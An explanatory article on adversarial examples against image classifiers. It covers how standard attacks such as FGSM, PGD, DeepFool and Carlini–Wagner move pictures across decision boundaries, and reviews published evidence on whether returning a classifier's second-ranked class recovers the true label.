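# Simple output-level defences against adversarial examples in image classifiers

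## What is an adversarial example, and what can a defence change at the output?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a picture, and the model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. If the picture shows a cat, a person would still see a cat after the change, but the classifier might return "dog" or "fire truck". Two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such pictures in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency (2025). Researchers have since developed many attacks and defences.

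Most defences work on the network or on the picture. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for automated attempts to break defences, lists three common approaches: training the network to classify adversarial examples correctly, rejecting them with a separate detector, and "purifying" the picture to remove the alteration. Output-level defences change only the network's answer. The simplest returns the network's second-ranked class instead of its first.

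### From picture to label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel in grey or three per pixel in colour, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The network turns that list into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and the classifier returns that class.

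Suppose a network with only four classes gives a picture of a cat these scores:

| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.0 | 0.704 |
| dog | 4.0 | 0.259 |
| fox | 2.0 | 0.035 |
| truck | −1.0 | 0.002 |

Cat is the top class and dog is the runner-up. The margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 1.0. The margin alone determines how many times more likely the top class is than the runner-up, which here is e^1.0, or about 2.7.

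Now suppose an attacker alters the picture so that the dog logit rises to 4.5 and the cat logit falls to 4.4. The label becomes dog, the margin shrinks to 0.1, and the true class is now the runner-up, so swapping the top two classes restores the correct label. The runner-up is always the second-ranked class for the picture the classifier receives, since the defender never sees the ranking for the original.

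### How small is small?

Let x be the original picture, y its true class and δ the perturbation, which is the list of changes to the pixel values. The altered picture x + δ is adversarial if δ is small and the classifier gives x + δ a class other than y. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a human annotator's label stay the same. Without either condition, painting a dog over a cat would count as an attack.

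Researchers use the numerical size of δ in place of human judgement, because nobody can consult a person at each step of a computation. The two measures that matter here are the L2 size, which is the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L-infinity size, which is the largest change to any single value. They can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by 1/255 gives an L-infinity size of about 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.5, whereas changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on both. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such measure captures human perception perfectly.

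The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation an attacker may use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why tiny budgets can be enough. They noted that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore smaller differences. But if a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × m × n. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and ε at 1/255, the score moves by about 5.9, which is more than the cat's lead of 1.0 in the table. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for this to be the main cause of adversarial examples.

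Budgets differ a lot between datasets. On MNIST, which has handwritten digits in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.25, reasoning that the pixels are essentially either ink or blank and that people can still read the result. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) allowed 16/255, or about 0.06. The third dataset common in this literature is CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes.

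Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker needs no perturbation in the other 20% of cases. A defence cannot restore a correct label that the network never gave, so it matters whether an experiment starts from all test images or only from those the network first classified correctly.

### The attacks

Most attacks use gradients. The gradient gives how fast some quantity, such as the loss, would rise or fall with a small change to each pixel value. The loss measures how badly the network does on the true class.

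Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It takes the full step even if a tenth of it would have changed the label. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result after each one to keep it within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the budget. Li and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 2/255 each, without stopping early if the label changed. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) found 20-step PGD more damaging than single-step FGSM on MNIST at most of the budgets tested, though at a budget of 0.02 the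 two were nearly level and the network still classified 97.58% of the digits correctly under PGD.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), instead looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong label. It treats the network as if it were linear around the current picture. For each other class, it divides the gap in scores by the rate at which that gap closes, which gives the distance to the boundary where the two classes tie. It steps to the nearest boundary and repeats the calculation until the label changes. The nearest boundary may not be the one for the class with the second-highest score. In the table above, the gap to fox is 3.0 and the gap to dog is only 1.0, but if the gap to fox closed four times as fast as the gap to dog, DeepFool would step towards the fox boundary. Because the procedure tends to converge on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. multiplied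 the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the picture just across.

The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack also seeks a small perturbation, using optimisation. Its L2 version minimises the squared size of δ plus a constant c times a penalty, where c is the smallest value found that still yields a successful attack. For a chosen target class t, the penalty is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with a minimum of −κ. The confidence parameter κ (kappa) therefore sets a margin. At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the target class ties with its best rival, and the optimisation then only shrinks δ. At κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until the target leads by 5 logits. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks, so a result against "C&W" generally describes images close to the boundary, and a higher κ is a very different test.

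*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduces HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the label the classifier returns, not its gradients. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and uses a binary search between it and the original to find the boundary. The attacker then tries many small random nudges around that boundary point, with one query for each. Averaging the nudges, with a plus sign where the label is wrong and a minus sign where it is right, gives an estimate of the gradient's direction. The attacker steps in that direction, searches back towards the original picture to find the boundary again, and repeats the process.

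A minimum-size attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its result lies near the decision boundary. A fixed-budget attack tries to maximise the classifier's error within a set perturbation size. Either kind can be untargeted, where any wrong class counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker chooses the class.

| Attack | Size of perturbation | Goal | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
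| FGSM | fixed budget | untargeted in its original form | gradients |
| BIM, PGD | fixed budget | untargeted, with targeted variants | gradients |
| DeepFool | minimum size | untargeted | gradients |
| C&W | minimum size; κ above 0 pushes past the boundary | targeted, or the closest of all targets | gradients |
| HopSkipJump | minimum size | either | labels only |

The choice of target can matter a great deal on a dataset with many similar classes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* observes that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. It therefore proposes a variant of BIM that targets the class the network rates least likely, so that a dog is classified as, say, an airplane.

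### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the whole system, including the network's structure and weights, and can compute any gradient. A transfer attacker lacks the target network and instead attacks a substitute, which they train or borrow. This works because adversarial examples for one network often fool another. A score-query attacker can submit pictures and read the probabilities or logits returned. A label-query attacker sees only the final label. Being limited to queries is not a great obstacle by itself. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, and NIST reports that recent attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

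The term "white-box" can be ambiguous for output-level defences, because an attacker may know every weight of the network without knowing that a rule changes its outputs. Both Li and colleagues and NIST define a white-box attacker as one who also knows the defence. In experiments, however, researchers commonly craft adversarial examples against the undefended network and apply the defence afterwards. A defence that withstands these examples may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

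### What a defence can do to the answer

One option is to alter the scores and keep the label. *The best defense is a good offense* (2017) returns slightly wrong probabilities without changing the top class, and the label stayed the same in every CIFAR-10 case it reports. The aim is to mislead attackers who use the scores to build an attack. Two more recent defences, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), have the same aim. An honest user who needs only the label is unaffected, but an adversarial image still gets its wrong label.

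A defender can also return a different label, in the hope that it is the true one. Li and colleagues used a small second network that takes only the 1,000 ImageNet logits as input and outputs corrected ones. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes an earlier test that adds random noise to the picture, checks whether some other class gains on the top class, and if so returns that class. This test is only loosely "output-level", since the network has to run again on noisy copies. *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2020) uses a replacement label to mislead the attacker instead. An outer layer keeps a history of queries and, when a series of them looks suspicious, returns the opposite class or some other class so that the attacker will conclude that the attack has already worked, and stop.

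A third option is to refuse to classify the picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes detectors that add an extra class for adversarial pictures. *Defending from adversarial examples with a two-stream architecture* (2019) runs two networks on the same picture and compares their answers to decide whether to reject it. Refusing avoids a wrong label but leaves the picture unclassified, which may be acceptable for a photo upload but is less so for a moving car.

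Finally, a defence can return a set of labels instead of just one. *A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries* (2021) describes a purpose-built network that returned about 3.5 labels on average for attacked pictures of digits, and the set almost always contained the correct one. There are only ten classes, so the user still has to find the correct label among about a third of them.

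### The runner-up rule

The runner-up rule belongs with the defences that return a different label, and it is about as simple as such a defence can be. Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, tested it as a baseline for a more elaborate method of their own. Let t be the top class and r the runner-up for the picture that the classifier receives. The rule then comes in three forms:

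- Always swap: return r for every picture.
- Swap on a trigger: run a test on the picture or its scores, return r if the test fires, and return t otherwise.
- Swap on a suspect list: draw up a list of classes in advance, return r if t is on the list, and return t otherwise.

Gupte and colleagues had the triggered form in mind, since they assumed that something had already detected the attack. This defence can recover the true label only when the trigger fires. If it fires on 80% of adversarial examples, the rule can recover at most 80% of their true labels, even if the runner-up is always right.

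The choice of detector also matters. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes a threshold on the logits that takes little compute and is meant as a first line of defence. It detects "over-optimized" examples, whose logits the attack has pushed to unusually extreme values. A minimum-size attack stops at the decision boundary, so it can succeed without pushing the logits that far. The threshold would therefore tend to miss the images in which the true class is most likely to be a close second.

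The suspect-list form is a trigger that depends only on the label. It relies on the finding that some attacks repeatedly produce the same few classes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) studied single perturbations that fool a network when added to most pictures, and found that the network mostly gave the altered pictures one of a handful of "dominant labels". *FG-UAP* (2022) reports the same pattern for its own universal perturbations. A defender could build the list using the method in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which estimates how likely each class is to be mistaken for each other class, adds up the probabilities for each wrong label, and keeps the labels with the highest totals. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) instead trains the network so that untargeted attacks produce designated classes, each of which the defender can map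 back to a true one.

Overriding predictions that fall in a listed class works better against universal perturbations than against attacks computed separately for each picture. DeepFool pushes a picture towards the nearest decision boundary, which may not lead to a listed class, and a targeted attacker who has seen the list can choose a class that is not on it. Even when there is no attack, the defence misclassifies every picture that the network correctly places in a listed class.

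If a defence always outputs the runner-up, whatever the top class is, it gets wrong every picture the network originally got right. Its accuracy on clean pictures therefore cannot exceed the network's original error rate. The MNIST classifier in *Evasion Attacks* was right on 98.63% of clean digits and would be right on at most 1.37% after the swap. For ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network that Li and colleagues list at 76.13%, the limit is 23.87%. The choice of when to swap therefore matters as much as the swap itself.

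## Why might the runner-up be the true class after an attack?

Returning the runner-up gives the right answer only if the true class is in second place after the attack. The chance of this depends mainly on how far the attacker pushed the image past the decision boundary.

### At the boundary

Suppose a network correctly assigns a picture to class A, and an attacker changes the picture gradually until the network assigns it to class B. The logits change continuously with the pixel values, so B's logit must equal A's at the decision boundary before it can exceed it. Just past the boundary, B ranks first and A second, unless a third class tied with them at the boundary. An attack that stops there leaves the true class as the runner-up.

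The swap does not depend on which wrong class wins. If DeepFool moved the cat picture from the earlier table across the fox boundary, cat would still be second just past that boundary, even though dog was the original runner-up.

For a linear classifier, it is possible to work out how far past the boundary the picture can go. Each class k has the logit z_k = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, and b_k is a constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the L2 distance from a picture x of class A to the point where A ties with class k:

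d_k = (z_A − z_k) / ‖w_A − w_k‖

The denominator is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two lists of weights, which is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close the gap between the logits. If B is the class with the nearest boundary, DeepFool's step is:

δ = d_B × (w_B − w_A) / ‖w_B − w_A‖

This closes the gap between A and B exactly. No other class C can have overtaken A, because that would take a perturbation longer than d_C, which is at least d_B. A and B therefore tie for first place. DeepFool's extra 2% then puts B ahead, and A is second as long as 1.02 × d_B is less than the distance to every other boundary.

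The same reasoning covers any attack on a linear classifier. A perturbation of L2 size s can push A below only those classes whose boundaries lie within a distance s. If s is smaller than the second-smallest distance, A must rank first or second. The result also holds for L-infinity budgets if the denominator is replaced by the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

Real networks are not linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. note that DeepFool may not find the smallest perturbation. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured how far DeepFool overshoots by shrinking its perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network. The share of pictures that still fooled the network fell sharply only when the perturbations were down to about 90% of their original size. DeepFool pictures therefore tend to lie somewhat further past the boundary than the 2% overshoot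 would put them, but they may still be close enough for the true class to come second. On MNIST, *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) found that DeepFool never pushed the true class below second place, whereas FGSM did for 43% of the digits.

### A three-class example

Suppose a network has three classes and an attacker perturbs an image of class A in a fixed direction. Let t be the size of the perturbation, and let the logits be 5 − t for A, 3 + t for B and 1 + 1.5t for C.

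| t | A | B | C | Top class | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | A | B |
| 1.02 | 3.98 | 4.02 | 2.53 | B | A |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.25 | B | A |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | B | C |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8.5 | C | B |

B starts 2 behind A and gains 2 per unit of t, so it overtakes A at t = 1. C starts 4 behind and gains 2.5 per unit, so it overtakes A at t = 1.6. The swap therefore recovers A only when t is between 1 and 1.6. At t = 2, it replaces one wrong label, B, with another, C. Below t = 1, the network's label is still correct, and the swap makes it wrong.

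Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) use the same calculation for real networks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, dividing each class's initial gap by the rate at which it closes. They found that the results matched the true logits well for small perturbations. Other evidence also suggests that the straight lines are a fair approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits for one MNIST digit as the perturbation grew, and the curves consisted of nearly straight segments. Carlini and Wagner checked 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found a correlation above 0.9 between the target's logit and the distance travelled towards the adversarial example.

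When a very small perturbation changes the prediction, usually only one other class was close enough to overtake the original. Cubuk et al. explained this by treating the logits as independent draws from a single distribution. Under that assumption, the share of pictures whose top two logits lie within a small distance d of each other is proportional to d, while the share whose first and third logits lie within d is proportional to d². Making d ten times smaller therefore cuts the first share to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. Real logits are not independent, but the measured gaps roughly followed this pattern for the highest-ranked classes in all the networks they examined.

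They also report that the original runner-up was the first class to overtake the top one in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50/255. *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) tests networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The label after untargeted FGSM was the original runner-up in only 30% to 41% of cases, compared with 66% to 73% for DeepFool. The two papers count different things, since a class can be the first to overtake A and still lose the lead by the time FGSM has taken its full step, as B does in the example once t passes 4. The larger number of classes probably also contributes to the gap.

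### What pushes the true class further down

A fixed-budget attack continues past the boundary. With a budget of t = 1.5, the attack in the example leaves A second. If the network had been less confident, so that A's logit started at 3.5 instead of 5, B would overtake A at t = 0.25 and C would at t = 1, and the same budget would leave A third. Pictures that start closest to the boundary end up furthest past it. This is a problem for the runner-up rule because those pictures are also the easiest to attack.

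The attack's loss can make this worse. FGSM, BIM and PGD usually raise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is p_k for each wrong class k and p_A − 1 for the true class A, where p is the softmax probability. At t = 2, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The gradient therefore still pushes A's logit down, with a weight of 0.91, and the logits of B and C up, although the label changed long before. No term in the loss keeps A in second place. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading (2018)* points out that iterative attacks can keep changing the logits even after the wrong class has reached full confidence.

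*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection (2019)* reports an MNIST experiment in which adversarial images had lower logits on average than correctly classified digits. The paper suggests that it may be easier for an attack to lower the other classes' logits than to raise the target's. If so, the true class could fall below classes whose logits have hardly changed.

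Whether the true class is the runner-up after a C&W attack depends largely on κ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning (2019)* notes that at κ = 0, a slight further change may undo the attack. A higher κ forces a larger lead. In the untargeted version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0 (2018)*, a software library of attacks and defences, the highest wrong class must lead the true class by κ. In the example, B leads A by 2t − 2, so κ = 0.5 takes the attack to t = 1.25, where A is still second, while κ = 2 takes it to t = 2, where A is third.

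The targeted version requires the target to lead every other class by κ. If the target is B, its lead over its closest rival grows to 1.2 at t = 1.6 and then shrinks, because C is rising faster than B. An attacker who wants a lead of 5 has to find another direction that keeps both A and C down. If both need to be suppressed, A and C will end up about equal, and either could be the runner-up.

The runner-up may also not be A after a targeted attack if the target began far down the ranking. A minimum-size untargeted attack stops at the edge of A's region, where A is tied with another class, but a minimum-size targeted attack stops at the edge of the target's region, where the target may be tied with a class other than A. If the attacker in the example wants C and continues in the same direction, C takes the lead only at t = 4, where it overtakes B with a logit of 7 and A's logit has fallen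 to 1.

A better attack on C might avoid this. If the attacker could find a direction that changed A and C at the same rates but left B at 3, C would overtake A at t = 1.6, with both at 3.4, and A would be second. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, expect this to happen fairly often because images have so many dimensions that many classes should border the true one. But reaching an unlikely class takes a larger perturbation, which gives other classes more opportunity to overtake A. On an ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed perturbations with an average size of 0.32 when any wrong class would do, 0.96 for an average target and 2.22 for the least likely class.

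### Why similar classes make it easier

Suppose C is one of three nearly identical classes, such as three breeds of sled dog, and all three have the logit 1 + 1.5t. At t = 1.6 they all overtake A, which drops from second to fifth. In the linear classifier, similar classes have similar weights, so a perturbation that raises one tends to raise the others. Their boundaries with A also lie at similar distances. If another class were nearly identical to B, the range of perturbation sizes over which A stayed second could be very narrow, and even a minimum-size attack might overshoot it.

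*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks (2021)* averaged the logits for each class over correctly classified images and found that the wrong classes with the highest averages accounted for more of the network's errors, on both ordinary and adversarial images. ImageNet has many similar classes, so several wrong classes may rank just behind the true one. By contrast, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* describes the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 as highly distinct, so a good result for the runner-up rule on those two datasets may not carry over to ImageNet.

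An attacker can also deliberately push the true class down the ranking. DeepFool moves the image toward one boundary, which may take it away from another. Tursynbek and colleagues' kFool instead adds the directions to several of the nearest boundaries, each scaled to the same length, and moves the image along the sum until the true class leaves the top k. These directions agree more closely when the rival classes are more alike. Pushing the true class out of the top three on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or the top five on ImageNet, required perturbations about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

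### When the argument holds

Morimoto et al. propose correcting adversarial examples by attacking them a second time, which relies on much the same geometry. They assume in their theoretical argument that the picture is very close to the boundary of its original class, that all classes except the true one and the wrong one have low logits, and that the model is effectively linear. These assumptions fit some attacks much better than others.

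| Assumption | Attacks that fit it | Attacks that strain or break it |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation is close to minimal | DeepFool, C&W at κ = 0, HopSkipJump | FGSM, BIM and PGD run to their full budget, C&W at high κ, LocalSearch |
| The model is locally linear | attacks with very small perturbations | FGSM with a large budget, attacks on very unlikely targets |
| Two classes dominate | untargeted minimum-size attacks, especially with distinct classes | targeted attacks on low-ranked classes, kFool, attacks that raise several wrong classes |

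HopSkipJump shows that an attacker does not need gradients to end up near the boundary. LocalSearch, which uses the network's scores, changes a few pixels at a time and stops as soon as the label changes. Morimoto and colleagues nevertheless place its results relatively far from the boundary, probably because each change is so coarse that the last one can carry the image well past it.

The runner-up rule depends less on linearity than a second attack does, because a second attack must move the image back across the boundary and the rule leaves the image unchanged. Just past the boundary of the true class, continuous logits are enough to make that class the runner-up. Further out, if the boundary is curved, a third class can overtake the true one sooner or later than the initial slopes suggest.

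The assumption that two classes dominate can fail even when the margin is tiny. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* describes attacks that give several chosen classes very high logits at once while the network's confidence in each stays low. If B and C had logits of 20 and 19.9 and the true class, A, had 0, the network would give B a probability of only about 52%. The runner-up would be C, although the margin alone would suggest a close call between B and A.

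## How well does returning the runner-up work against different attacks?

If the geometric argument is right, the swap should recover most images from attacks that stop at the decision boundary and few from attacks that continue past it. Experiments support this for C&W and PGD, but their results for DeepFool conflict sharply.

In the most direct test, Gupte and colleagues attacked images in four ways and counted how often the runner-up was the correct label. They used 500 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of ten classes, although the networks still chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most of the tests were on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Instead of the runner-up, their own method returns the first new label that appears as they strip detail from the picture. The last column gives its results.

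| Attack on ResNet-18 | ε | Runner-up correct | First new label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | none | 96.4% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 8.8% | 46.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 6.6% | 41.9% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 10.2% | 55.5% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.6% | 37.6% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 6.4% | 28.1% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

For PGD and FGSM, ε is the L-infinity budget. DeepFool has no budget, so its ε is presumably the overshoot past the decision boundary, either 1% or 10%.

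The C&W result is what we would expect from the geometry. Gupte et al. plotted the ten highest logits for sample images and saw that C&W mostly lowered the true class's logit and raised one other class's logit to just above it. FGSM changed many of the logits.

PGD took 80 steps of ε/12, which add up to more than six times the budget, so it had plenty of room to keep going after the label changed. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023) reports that 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 significantly lowered the true class's logit in 99.69% of cases, usually by more than any other class's. The wrong class's logit rose a lot and the rest barely moved. Suppose PGD did this to the cat picture from the first example, raising dog from 4 to 9 and cutting cat from 5 to 1. Fox, still at 2, would become the runner-up.

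Returning the runner-up does not always work well even against C&W. On VGG-11, an older network, the runner-up was correct for only 71.6% of C&W images. With about 500 images, chance would shift this figure by only a few percentage points, so the difference from 96.4% is too large to be due to chance. Gupte and colleagues do not explain the difference or report the value of κ they used.

### Stripping detail until the label changes

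*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that beat returning the runner-up, originally as a way to detect attacks. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. Researchers usually treat each picture in a dataset as one data point, which takes a great deal of computation when the pictures are large. Jere et al. instead treated each row of a single picture as a data point. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels then becomes a matrix X with 224 rows and 672 columns, which has at most 224 components.

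Keeping only the first k components gives a simplified picture:

X_k = X W_k W_kᵀ

Here W_k holds the k directions in which the rows vary most. The picture loses its weakest patterns first as k falls. In the version that Gupte and colleagues used, the procedure has four steps:

1. Classify the full picture and note the top class.
2. Remove the weakest remaining component, rebuild the picture and classify it again.
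3. Repeat until the top class changes. Record k, the number of components left, and p, the network's score for the class that has just taken the lead.
4. Give the pair (k, p) to a small classifier that has learned to tell clean pictures from adversarial ones.

Jere and colleagues reported that such a classifier was right 94.81% of the time when they trained and tested it on the same attack and network, and 93.36% across different ones. They tested C&W, DeepFool and an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, with 100 adversarial images for each combination of attack and network.

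Gupte and colleagues repeated the experiment and called the earlier results highly optimistic. Their detectors reached 99.0% on C&W, but only 83.5% to 86.0% on DeepFool, 58.5% to 82.5% on PGD and 64.0% to 84.0% on FGSM. The test sets seem to have held equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, in which case guessing would score about 50%. The runner-up figures in the table assume perfect detection, so a defender who relied on one of these detectors would recover fewer PGD images than the 10.2% shown.

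When the detector flags an image, the defender can return either the runner-up for the full image or the class that became the top prediction in step 3. The class from step 3 was correct more often against every attack. For C&W on ResNet-18 it was correct every time, even when the true class was not the runner-up. On VGG-11 it was correct for 83.4% of C&W images, compared with 71.6% for the runner-up.

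Gupte et al. concede that there is no obvious reason for the first new label to be the right one. A plausible explanation is that removing components damages the perturbation more than it damages the object. A true class that the attack had pushed to fifth place could then rise to first before the second-place class did. The runner-up rule uses the scores while the perturbation is still intact, so it cannot benefit from this.

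The improvement takes more computing time, because the network may have to classify altered copies of the same picture more than 200 times. Since it relies on these copies, the method is not strictly an output-level defence. It also stops working when the perturbation is large enough. At an FGSM budget of 0.5, half the full brightness range, neither label was correct for more than 2% of images.

Detection and correction do not always succeed on the same images. For PGD at ε = 0.01, the first new label was correct for 55.5% of all adversarial images and 64.0% of those that the simpler detector caught. For FGSM at ε = 0.1, it was correct for 11.1% of all adversarial images but only 2.7% of those caught.

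### The conflict over DeepFool

A recovery rate of 8.8% against DeepFool seems inconsistent with the geometry, because an image only 1% past the boundary of its true class should nearly always have that class as the runner-up.

Failed DeepFool attacks cannot account for the result, although they would lower the score because the swap would replace correct labels with wrong ones. The first new label, which by definition differs from the top label, was correct for 46.8% of the images, so the top label was wrong for at least that many. Even if all the other attacks failed, the runner-up recovered the correct label in at most 8.8 of every 46.8 successful attacks, or 19%.

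A much larger experiment found the opposite. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, attacked 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on each of four networks and recorded how far the true class fell in the ranking. On all four networks, DeepFool never pushed the true class below third place and almost always swapped the top two classes.

Their measure, which they call the fooling rate at rank K, is the share of images whose true class falls outside the top K after the attack. It gives the recovery rate of the runner-up rule directly:

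recovery rate = (FR@1 − FR@2) / FR@1

If an attack changes the label of 90% of images and pushes the true class below second place for 9% of all images, returning the runner-up recovers the correct label in 81 of every 90 successful attacks, or 90%.

Other results are consistent with this. In Tursynbek and colleagues' tests on MNIST, DeepFool never pushed the true class below second place. Li and colleagues' 2019 study of logit correction offers some indirect support from ImageNet. The input logit that mattered most to their correcting network was always that of the true class for DeepFool, but for PGD it was usually the logit for "manhole cover", whatever the picture showed. A corrector trained on DeepFool images recovered 76.1% of DeepFool images and none of the PGD images.

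I would therefore expect the rule to do well against DeepFool as its designers described it.

The low figure more likely arose because Gupte and colleagues ran the attack in a way that pushed images well past the decision boundary, but their memo does not give the perturbation sizes needed to confirm this.

Mopuri and colleagues found much the same pattern for C&W, though it depended on the attack's settings. Raising the learning rate on GoogLeNet pushed the true class further down and distorted the images more.

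For attacks with a fixed budget, their results agree with the memo. They summarised each attack by the area under its curve, which is roughly the average of FR@K for K up to 100. For PGD with a budget of 10/255, this was between 0.68 and 0.83. FR@K never increases as K rises, so FR@2 must be at least about as high as the average. The true class was therefore in the top two for at most about a third of the PGD images on any network, and at most 17% on GoogLeNet.

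An iterative attack aimed at the least likely class had a smaller area than PGD on every network, with areas from 0.43 to 0.66. *FDA* (2019), which proposes its own attack, notes that aiming at the least likely class can leave the original class with a relatively high probability. PGD directly lowers the probability of the true class, whereas a targeted attack mainly has to raise the probability of its target.

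### Untargeted and targeted attacks on similar classes

*Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) compares VGG-19's full ranking of ImageNet classes before and after an attack. It includes only successful attacks on images that the network had first classified correctly, about 550 for each attack method.

One of their examples is a photograph of a toy poodle. The network originally gave "toy poodle" a probability of 0.62 and "miniature poodle" 0.37. After FGSM, "miniature poodle" was first at 0.566 and "toy poodle" second at 0.428, so returning the runner-up would have given the correct class. A targeted C&W attack instead put "snowmobile" first. The top five classes each had a probability of about 0.005, and "toy poodle" was 11th. When hundreds of classes have nearly equal probabilities, the runner-up could be almost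 any of them. Here it was another breed of dog, a Chesapeake Bay retriever.

The untargeted attacks Brama et al. tested were FGSM, C&W and Boundary Attack, which uses only the returned labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original picture. These attacks usually changed only the order of the top few classes, and sometimes only swapped the first two. The targeted attacks disturbed the whole ranking. Brama et al. do not report how often the true class came second, so their results show a tendency but do not give a recovery rate.

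Brama and colleagues' FGSM images look much easier to correct than those in the memo, where the runner-up was right at most 6.4% of the time. This may be because they used the Foolbox library, whose older versions increased the FGSM step gradually and stopped once the label changed, making FGSM behave more like a minimum-size attack. Gupte and colleagues applied the full step every time.

### An attack that kept producing one label

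The suspect-list form of the rule was tested separately in a 2018 competition between attacks and defences. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe their entries, which won both attack tracks and came third in defence.

For their untargeted attack, the team used an adversarial transformation network, which is trained in advance to turn clean pictures into adversarial ones. It needs no gradients when it runs, which helped with the competition's time limit. The rules allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, so the team took a network built for changes of up to 16 levels and doubled its perturbations. These covered the pictures in patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces, and most classifiers labelled the pictures "Jigsaw puzzle" regardless of what they showed.

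Their defence kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, added random noise, and passed the result to five networks trained on adversarial examples. They then added a rule called "Avoid", which returns the second most probable class when the top class is "Jigsaw puzzle". They measured accuracy on 1,000 images with and without the rule.

| Images | Without "Avoid" | With "Avoid" |
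|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| FGSM | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Momentum iterative method | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial transformation network | 23.8% | 42.0% |

The momentum iterative method is a variant of BIM that smooths the direction of its steps. Neither it nor FGSM favours the jigsaw label, so the rule made no difference against either attack.

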